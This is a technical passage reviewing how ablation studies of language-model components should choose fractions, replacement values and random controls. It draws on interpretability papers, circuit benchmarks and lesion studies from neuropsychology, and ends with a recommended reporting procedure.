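*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports even less agreement for the names task in GPT-2 small. Across 7,561 analyses with different but defensible settings, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Unlike Makou and colleagues, Mahale found that the circuits also behaved differently. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and even if a circuit of 10,000 contains all of a circuit of 10, the two share only 0.1% of their combined connections. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of size. Among circuits of the same size, the conclusions agreed more often than those from random circuits.

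## When does a large ablation give a false answer?

Removing more components can lower accuracy in more ways. A large set is likely to include components that every task needs. It also includes components the localiser ranked lower, which matter little for the behaviour under study, and removing it gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training. A large drop in accuracy can therefore be weak evidence about the selected components. For example, when the grammar units were ablated at 5%, random removal did nearly as much harm.

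### A 50% cut-off that removes 1% of neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used other tasks as a control, as Han and colleagues did. They compared the components for each of six tasks with those for the other five, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, questions about the colour of an object in a short text, easy science exam questions, and hard science exam questions.

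Li and Subramani's cut-offs of 50%, 75% and 85% are percentages of prompts, not of neurons ablated. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every MLP neuron and listed the top 10%. At the 50% cut-off, a neuron joined the task's set, which they call a circuit, if it was on at least half of the lists. Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, so each list holds about 24,000, but the average circuit at the 50% cut-off has only 2,242, or 0.9% of the total. A higher cut-off means a smaller ablation, and going from 50% to 75% shrinks the circuits five- to tenfold.

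The same settings also give circuits of very different sizes for different tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions has 173 neurons (0.07% of the total), and the one for colour questions has 6,874 (2.9%).

Li and Subramani report two measures:

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing the circuit) / intact accuracy,

specificity gap = drop on a task from removing its own circuit − average drop on that task from removing the other five circuits.

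Necessity is the gap between the scores after targeted and random ablation, as a share of the intact model's score. The table gives averages over all models and tasks at the 50% cut-off. EAP-IG and RelP both score a component by multiplying a gradient by the change in the component's activation between a prompt and an altered version of that prompt, but they compute the gradient differently.

| Components, scoring method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
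|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 56% | 59% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 11% | 14% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 49% | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 50% | 45% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG selects have the highest necessity in the table but almost no specificity. A researcher who compared the addition circuit only with random components would conclude that it carries addition, even though removing another task's circuit harms addition about as much on average.

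At stricter cut-offs the neuron circuits nearly vanish, because few neurons rank high on almost every prompt. Necessity fell from about 51% at the 50% cut-off to between 5% and 19% at the 85% cut-off. Zero and mean ablation agreed well at all three cut-offs, with correlations of at least 0.94 for necessity and at least 0.85 for the specificity gap.

Circuits became less task-specific when Li and Subramani took the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%. The average specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. The colour circuit in Gemma 2 2B grew to 36,868 neurons, 15% of the total. The added neurons are less relevant to the circuit's own task and more likely to matter for others, much as a large enough set of induction heads starts to include function-vector heads.

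The circuits' unequal sizes make the specificity gap harder to interpret, because a circuit can do more harm to its own task just by being bigger. Size could explain part of the gap for colour questions, but it cannot explain the gap for hard science questions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the hard science circuit's 173 neurons reduced accuracy on that task by more than half, while removing the other circuits, which average about 2,600 neurons, reduced it by less than a third.

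### Circuits that take nearly every MLP block

The coarser circuits lack specificity partly because there are so few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so 10% of these components is about 24. In the instruction-tuned version, four of the six circuits that EAP-IG finds consist entirely of MLP blocks, with about 22 to 24 in each. Any two sets of 22 drawn from 26 blocks must share at least 18, so these circuits could hardly have been specific, whatever the blocks do.

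The random control also fails here. Li and Subramani drew it from outside the circuit and matched it to the circuit in the number and type of components, but only two to four MLP blocks are outside the circuit. The control must have removed far fewer MLP blocks than the circuit ablation did, which may account for much of the circuit's apparent necessity in the Gemma models.

The Llama models, which have 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads, are a fairer test because about two thirds of each circuit consists of heads. Their specificity gaps under zero ablation were still close to zero (−0.6 and 0.2 points), so the conclusion that whole heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate a task does not depend on Gemma. Changing the scoring method also altered the circuits more than changing the task did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task,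 and 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, using only components that were on the list for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. When the components exclusive to addition were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. So a set of components that looks unspecific when removed as a whole can still contain a mechanism that mainly serves one task.

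### Damage from the replacement value

Even with a well-chosen set, part of the drop can be spoofing, which is harm caused by the replacement value rather than by the loss of information. Li and Janson separate the two with an argument that applies to a set of any size. Let loss(a) be the model's expected loss, measured against the intact model's predictions, when a component always outputs the constant a. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes loss(a).

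Zeros, averages and values from a random other input all have one property in common: they carry no information about the current input. They therefore delete the same information, and any difference in loss between them must come from the replacement. With random values, the expected loss is an average of loss(a) over many values of a, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Hence

harm from the replacement ≥ loss(chosen method) − loss(a*).

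The inequality gives only a bound because a* may itself add some loss. For the median head or MLP block on the names task, optimal ablation caused only 18% as much loss as counterfactual ablation, which substitutes values from another input. At least four fifths of the loss from counterfactual ablation therefore came from the substituted values themselves. Optimal ablation also ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did (rank correlation 0.91), whereas the correlation for zero ablation was 0.59. Zero ablation can therefore change the ranking of components as well as their measured importance.

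Replacement values that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose one neuron outputs 2 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 0 when it is plural, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of subject are equally common, both neurons average 1. Setting both to 1 gives later layers a combination that never occurs in training, and so does setting both to 0. Each additional pair of related neurons in the ablated set can add another such conflict. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are ablated, so the constants for a large set have to be found together. Li and Janson note that doing this for every candidate circuit is computationally infeasible.

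The replacement value does not always decide the result. In Li and Subramani's experiments, specificity was somewhat higher with averages than with zeros. They used a separate average for each component and token position, which is much gentler than the single average Kryvosheieva and colleagues used for all units.

### Is there a fraction that is always too large?

If general damage always took over at some fraction, researchers could simply stay below it. The evidence is against any such limit.

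Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, masked a random 15% of "neurons" in GPT-2 models fine-tuned for individual tasks. Across the seven tests scored by accuracy, the average drop was 1.1 points. When they masked less than 2%, selected with a brain-imaging method that finds groups of components active at the same time, the average drop was 18.3 points.

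Their neurons, like most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons, are single coordinates of an MLP block's output. GPT-2 has 9,216 such coordinates, 768 in each of its 12 blocks. Masking one does not stop the embedding, the attention heads and the other 11 MLP blocks from contributing to the same coordinate of the residual stream.

Zeroing a unit, by contrast, removes everything in the coordinate so far. If a study zeroes a random 5% of units in a model with 32 layers, each coordinate has 32 chances to be hit, and the share that loses its contents at least once is

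1 − 0.95³² = 81%.

At 1%, the share is 28%. Masking 15% of MLP outputs caused a loss of 1.1 points, while zeroing 5% of units in the grammar study caused a loss of 12.7. These repeated hits probably explain much of that difference. The fine-tuning may also have contributed to the difference, since each GPT-2 model had only one narrow task to perform.

The average drop was small, but the loss on grammar was larger. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are acceptable, random masking lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 73.8%. Answering "acceptable" every time would score 69.1%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over that strategy.

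Liu and colleagues also kept the selected outputs and masked the rest. With only 1,281 outputs left, 14% of the total, a GPT-2 model classified news articles with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 86.1% when intact. Masking most components of one kind can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged if the right ones remain.

Masking the selected outputs had a much stronger effect in larger models, which had to write out their answers. Qwen2.5 3B's score for judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell from 84.4% to zero. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. Liu and colleagues observed that it could no longer produce coherent text, so its score of zero is not evidence that the masked outputs deal with sentiment.

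Whole layers behave differently again. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studies hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with methods of passing information between tokens that need less computation. One of these models, Qwen3.5 0.8B, has 6 layers with full attention and 18 with one such method, linear attention. Borobia and colleagues removed either all the layers of one type or the same number of randomly chosen layers, passing each removed layer's input straight to the next layer. The intact model averages 47.6% on five benchmarks and has a perplexity of 7.6.

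| Layers removed | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, random | Perplexity, targeted | Perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with full attention (25%) | 21.0% | 20.6% | 625 | 41,154 |
| 18 with linear attention (75%) | 20.2% | 19.9% | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |

Random removal did more harm than targeted removal, with perplexity 66 times as high when six layers were removed. The accuracy scores barely differ because they are all near the level of guessing, roughly 20% on this mix of tests.

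The factor of 66 comes from one of the five random draws, which included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the attention layers. Averaging the logarithms of perplexity, which gives a single extreme draw less weight, would lower the random figure to at most about 1,250. The first layer uses linear attention, so the targeted removal of attention layers could never include it, while a random choice of six layers out of 24 includes it a quarter of the time.

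For 18 layers, both perplexities are so high that the difference between them means little. Removing six random layers from a conventional transformer of similar size did even more damage, raising perplexity to about 640,000 times its normal value. Removing a quarter of the layers is thus far too much for either model, although a GPT-2 model can lose most of its MLP outputs.

Removing a larger fraction of components can be more informative than removing a smaller one. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2 1B, which has 272 heads and MLP blocks, through its training. On colour questions late in training, removing the circuit built from the top 10% of components hurt accuracy no more than removing random components. With the top 30%, removing the circuit left accuracy at 28–30%, compared with 38–63% for random removal.

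### When one task is simply harder

Neuropsychologists have long known that a drop on one task without a drop on another does not prove that the damage hit something specific to the first task. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts experiments that the psychologist Karl Lashley described in 1930. Rats that had learned a complex maze were seriously impaired once damage exceeded 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was. Rats in a simpler maze were unaffected by damage to as much as 50%. A researcher who tested only 30% lesions would have seen impairment in the complex maze but not in the simpler one, and might have wrongly inferred that the lesions had hit a centre for complex mazes.

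In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber suggested that any large lesion may have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. When two tasks use the same resource but one needs more of it, the general effect can look like the specific one. Neuropsychologists call the result a resource artefact.

Suppose a hard task and an easy task depend on the same pool of components. The hard task needs 90% of the pool and the easy one 50%. Both have an intact accuracy of 95%, guessing gives 50%, and accuracy falls in proportion once less than the necessary amount is left:

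accuracy = 50% + 45% × min(1, r/n),

where r is the share of the pool that remains and n is the share the task needs. A researcher selects one set of components for each task and removes the same number from each set. The set selected for the hard task happens to contain more of the pool.

| Ablation | Pool left | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Set selected for the hard task | 45% | 72.5% | 90.5% |
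| Set selected for the easy task | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Set selected for the easy task, enlarged | 45% | 72.5% | 90.5% |

Removing the "hard" set lowers accuracy by 22.5 points on the hard task and 4.5 on the easy one. Removing the "easy" set changes nothing. A reader would naturally conclude that the hard task has its own specialised components, and matching the two sets for size does not prevent that conclusion.

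To separate specialisation from severity, the researcher can enlarge the "easy" set until removing it also lowers the hard-task score by 22.5 points. The easy-task score then falls by 4.5 points, the same loss as from removing the other set. The two sets have the same effect at equal severity, so specialisation isn't needed to explain the original difference between them. If the "easy" set had served the easy task, removing it would have lowered that task's score by much more than 4.5 points.

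Yeates, Wills and colleagues examined state-trace analysis with a neural network in *State-trace analysis* (2014). The method extends the comparison to every level of damage by plotting performance on one task against performance on the other. In the example, points from both sets fall on the same curve, with the larger ablations further along it. Specialised sets would give separate curves.

Following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that resource artefacts can even imitate a double dissociation. This can happen when accuracy on one task falls early and then levels off, while accuracy on the other holds up for longer and then collapses. A mild ablation might leave accuracies of 70% on the first task and 95% on the second, and a severe one 65% and 55%. Each ablation seems to impair a different task, but the severe one is worse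 on both, so a single resource could explain both results. Better evidence requires that ablating each set of components harms its own task more than ablating the other set does.

Li and Subramani's specificity gap compares how much performance on a task falls when its own neuron circuit is ablated with how much it falls when other tasks' circuits are ablated. If the circuits differed only in severity, ablating the mildest ones would harm their own tasks less than ablating the others would. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating a task's own circuit did far more harm for four of the six tasks, including the hard science questions, whose circuit has 173 neurons. Differences in severity alone are unlikely to explain this result.

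### Lesions in small networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how easily a network with no separate parts for its two tasks produces misleading patterns. The network had 16 hidden units and learned to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. This exception applied to 32 of the 256 strings.

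| Damage | Errors on ordinary strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled down | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection cut | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Scaling down all the weights damages the whole network, yet it wipes out performance on the exceptions and spares everything else, so general damage can look perfectly selective. The single removals are more worrying because some hurt the exceptions more and others hurt everything else more, so they would pass the test of comparing each task across ablations.

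Bullinaria attributes such reversals to the size of the network. When there are so few hidden units, one unit can contribute more to an output than the sum of all contributions, because some of them cancel out. In larger networks the reversals disappeared, and the only remaining difference was that the exceptions were more vulnerable. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Today's transformers are much larger, but size may not protect them completely, since a few neurons or a single head can have a very large effect.

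The same simulations showed that patterns a network learns quickly, because they are regular or frequent, survive more damage. In an earlier model of English past tenses, irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, but they had appeared up to 15 times as often in training. If this carries over to language models, one grammatical rule may survive an ablation better than another simply because it was more common in the training text.

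### Matching severity in language models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models of about 1 billion parameters and zeroed a random 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They used another language model to check the output for symptoms of aphasia. They compared damage to attention with damage to feed-forward blocks only within the same model, layer and severity level.

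The overall harm was similar, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. But feed-forward damage led to more answers that were vague or off-topic, while attention damage led to more problems with fluency and word form. Damaging the same percentage of weights may not do equal harm, partly because feed-forward matrices are usually larger than attention matrices. Roll and colleagues therefore also compared cases with a similar total number of symptoms, and the types of symptoms still differed.

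The difference is modest, and Roll and colleagues treat the lesions as a stress test rather than a picture of what each component normally does. Larger models also require more damage before any effect appears. At 7 billion parameters, ablation within a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

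## How should a study choose and report the fraction?

A study that ablates only one fraction can rank two models in either order, depending on the fraction. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' scores, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B lose the following numbers of points, averaged over the three language benchmarks:

| Ablated fraction | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.25% | 6.0 | 4.9 |
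| 0.5% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 21.2 |

Under targeted ablation, GPT-2 XL loses slightly more than Llama at the two smallest fractions, the models tie at 0.5%, and Llama loses far more at 1%. The tie disappears if the loss from random ablation is subtracted. At 0.5%, random ablation lowers GPT-2 XL's score by 1.6 points and Llama's by 0.2, so the difference between targeted and random ablation is 6.6 points in GPT-2 XL and 8.0 in Llama.

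An obvious remedy is to average the drop over the whole curve. The four fractions double at each step, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and joining the points with straight lines gives

average drop = (½D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + ½D₄) / 3,

where D₁ to D₄ are the four drops in order. The result is 7.2 points for GPT-2 XL and 8.2 for Llama. But other reasonable averages of the same data give different answers:

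| Average taken over | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the fraction, 0.125% to 1% | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| The fraction itself, 0.125% to 1% | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Logarithm of the fraction, 0.125% to 0.5% | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Logarithm of the number of units, 164 to 768 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

Averaging over the fraction itself doubles how much more Llama loses than GPT-2 XL, because more than half of the range lies between 0.5% and 1%, where Llama loses most. If the average stops at 0.5%, GPT-2 XL loses more. GPT-2 XL also loses more when the models are compared by the number of units removed, because Llama has 1.7 times as many units, so 768 units are 1% of GPT-2 XL but only 0.59% of Llama. If the curves are roughly straight between the measured points, this holds at every number of units that both curves cover.

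The right axis depends on the claim. The fraction suits a claim about how concentrated an ability is within a model, and the count suits a claim about how much harm removing a given number of components can do. A comparison of models has to name the axis and the range along with the average.

### Scores for a whole curve

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which researchers released in 2025 to compare methods of finding circuits, builds an average of this kind into its scoring. It reverses the usual ablation: it keeps the selected circuit and gives everything else its activations on a contrasting input. A circuit size of 1% therefore means that the other 99% is ablated. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

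f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the margin between the correct answer and the answer to the contrasting input, N is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 has the same average margin as the intact model. The benchmark measures f at sizes of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with the whole model as the end point, and computes two scores:

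CPR = area under f, as the size goes from 0 to 1,

CMD = area between f and 1, over the same range.

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits strongly favour the correct answer. A CMD (circuit-model distance) of zero means the circuits match the intact model at every size.

A curve's average distance from 1 is at least the distance of its average from 1, so CMD is at least |CPR − 1|. Yet in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, the best entry for the names task in GPT-2 small has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. A single series of circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from different selections of components.

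*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that currently leads on CPR. The method learns a ranking by training on circuits of randomly varying size. It averages 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up averages 1.95. On CMD, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best score on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

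A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits' margin averages more than five times the intact model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the correct answer. The method is then very good at finding components that push towards the answer, but the circuits describe the intact model poorly. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Arora and colleagues' circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. Over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, its CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. A random ranking scores around 0.7.

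CPR also reveals little about small circuits, because sizes between 0.1% and 1% take up less than 1% of its linear axis. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ranking scores about 0.25 because faithfulness has to rise from roughly 0 to 1 between half the model and all of it. They propose a compactness score, which measures how often the circuit still favors the original answer and averages this over the logarithm of circuit size. Sizes between 0.1% and 1% then receive a third of the weight.

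Vaidyanathan and colleagues also average over the logarithm of circuit size, and they count any faithfulness above 1 as 1. They compare two rankings of heads for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B. Faithfulness rises from the smallest circuits onward with the first ranking, but with the second it stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the model, and later exceeds 1. The second ranking has the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94), while the first has the higher logarithmic score (0.76 against 0.59). The logarithmic score is the relevant one for a claim that a small set of components carries a behaviour.

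A logarithmic axis has a weakness when a model has few components. GPT-2 small has 157, counting each attention head, each MLP block and the input as one, so 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% all round down to zero components. Those sizes span nearly a quarter of the axis but provide no information about the ranking.

Two further measures from the same study apply directly to ablation. "Kill" is the loss of margin from ablating the top-ranked heads, divided by the loss from ablating all heads. "Net" is the kill on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average kill on the model's other tasks, with any task that improves counted as zero. Net can show failures that kill misses. In Qwen3 1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, so removing the heads harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

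Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute both measures for the top 1 to 25 heads. Twenty-five heads make up 2.4% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 17% of those in GPT-2 small, so the two models' scores cover very different fractions.

### Choosing the random control

How informative a whole-curve score is depends on its control, the random components removed for comparison. Researchers can draw these components uniformly or match them to the targeted ones on some property. If removing the targeted components still does more harm than removing the matched ones, that property cannot explain the difference.

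| The random set matches the selected set in | Explanation ruled out | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Removing this many components always does this much harm | The selected components are in more sensitive layers |
| Number and layer | Some layers are more sensitive | The selected components are more active |
| Number, layer and size of activation | The ablation disturbs the model more | The selected components serve many behaviours |

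The choice of control can matter a great deal. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* selected 1,077 neurons in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that were highly active on four kinds of prompt, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Zeroing them lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 75.2% to zero. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by only 2.7 points, but zeroing neurons with unusually large weights lowered it by 48.1. The selected set still did the most harm, but choosing neurons by weight size, which is unrelated to the selection procedure, produced almost two thirds of the same drop. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing large-weight neurons lowered the score by 11.8 points, so the importance of weight size varies between models.

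In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) give a good example of matching random sets to the selected heads by layer. They searched Pythia 410M for heads that respond to the balance of evidence. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and they measured how changing the proportion of Bs shifted the model's preference between two answer words. Zeroing between 1 and 12 selected heads removed 66–92% of this shift. Zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2–7%, with 120 sets drawn in each run.

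Li and colleagues then gave the model 16 short reports about which of two states was true, such as whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. They had selected eight heads (2.1%) using only prompts made of symbols. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets matched by layer. Therefore, neither the heads' layers nor a selection that happened to fit the test items explains the effect. The heads could still be unusually active, or matter for many tasks besides weighing evidence.

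Matching by activation size deals with the first of these possibilities. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted language-specific neurons from their average activation on their own language to their average on other languages. As a control, it shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the random neurons harmed the target language about 1% as much as shifting the language-specific ones. The control also harmed the target and other languages equally, so a disturbance of this size did not appear to be selective by itself.

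*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 internal features of Llama 3.3 70B associated with self-correction, and self-correction became much rarer. Ablating three sets of random features, matched by how often as well as how strongly they were active, did not produce this reduction.

Close matching is not always possible, because an outlier dimension may have no counterpart of similar size in its layer. A control that leaves the outlier unmatched is weaker than it looks. Excluding the outlier from the selected set avoids this problem.

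### How many random draws?

Three draws, a common choice, are too few for most purposes. A simple test asks how often a random set does at least as much harm as the selected one:

p = (1 + number of random draws at least as harmful) / (1 + number of draws).

With three draws, p cannot be lower than 0.25, however large the gap. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

The number of draws a study needs depends on how much their scores vary. If the scores of individual draws have a standard deviation of s, the average of n draws has a standard error of s/√n. If Gemma 2B's unusual result at 1% came from one draw near 43% and two near 69%, the standard deviation would be 15 points and the standard error of the average 8.7. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 56 draws. For a model whose draws differ by only a point or so, three would be plenty.

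A study needs the most draws when severe damage is rare. If each draw removes a random 1% of a model's units, a 95% chance of removing at least one critical unit takes about 100 draws when the model has 3 critical units, 34 when it has 9 and 15 when it has 20. A study with fewer draws may miss the damage or, as happened to Borobia and colleagues, report an average that depends almost entirely on one draw. Reporting the median and the full range as well shows when this has happened.

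Researchers can get smoother curves for the same effort by shuffling all the components once per draw and removing the first 0.125%, then the first 0.25%, and so on. Each draw gives a complete random curve in which the larger sets contain the smaller ones, as in the targeted ablation.

### A procedure

1. Choose the kind of component and the replacement value, then run a few random ablations to find the fraction at which random damage becomes substantial, for example 5 points. This pilot involves no selected components, so it cannot favour a fraction at which they look important.
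2. Fix the fractions in advance, in doubling steps from below 0.1% up to that point. For attention heads, start with one head and double the count.
3. Rank the components once, and measure both accuracy and log-probability on held-out items.
4. For every fraction, report the number of components, the targeted and random curves, the spread of the random draws, and the gap.
5. Repeat the measurements on at least one unrelated task that the intact model does well, and compare the tasks at equal severity.
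6. State the range of fractions over which the claim holds.

The pilot is necessary because the upper limit differs so much between kinds of component. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* found that removing random neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered its average score by 0.3 points at 0.1%, 6.7 at 0.3% and about 23 at 0.6%. Removing a random 1% of units from the same model lowered its score on the language benchmarks by only about one point. A series that ends at 1% would therefore remove too many of those neurons but too few units.

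Han and colleagues' comparison of domains is a good example to follow for the unrelated task. They also shuffled the assignment of tasks to domains 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce an equally large difference. Testing a second replacement value is worth the extra runs, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues' gap at 1% shrank by almost two thirds when they changed the value.

A claim that follows the last step might read: "In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the highest-ranked language units lowers accuracy more than zeroing random units at all four fractions tested, from 0.125% to 1% (163 to 1,310 units). The gap grows from 1.5 to 20.2 points." This claim does not extend to 5% or to other replacement values, and it does not address whether the units serve only language.

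### Costs, and the case for a single threshold

With seven fractions from 0.0625% to 4% and 20 random draws at each, the procedure requires 148 evaluations per task, including one of the intact model. A single fraction with three draws requires five. Researchers can avoid much of the extra computation by running most of the draws on a sample of the test items, or by using fewer draws at small fractions, where removing random sets usually has little effect.

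There are still good reasons to use one threshold. AlKhamissi and colleagues defend a fixed set of units because it makes models comparable and does not depend on the experiment that follows. Setting the threshold in advance also prevents researchers from trying several and keeping the one that gives the most impressive result. Any study with adjustable settings carries this temptation. For example, JuntaLearner's average net score rises from 0.48 to 0.54 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues choose the best setting for each task instead of one per model. They rightly report both figures.

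Sometimes a measurement takes too much work to repeat many times. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* ablated six models in several ways each and used every damaged model to predict brain scans from 112 people. Removing the top 1% of the weights important to all languages reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60%. But in Qwen2.5 7B it also raised perplexity from 6.75 to 3.8 million, so the predictions came from a model that could no longer process language. Even one smaller fraction would have helped to show whether the predictions get worse before the model loses its ability to process language.

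A reasonable compromise is to fix one main threshold in advance and also test half and twice that fraction. With 20 random draws at the main threshold and three at each of the others, this takes 30 evaluations. For GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, a main threshold of 0.5% would have shown a tie, and the results at 0.25% and 1% would have shown that the two curves cross.
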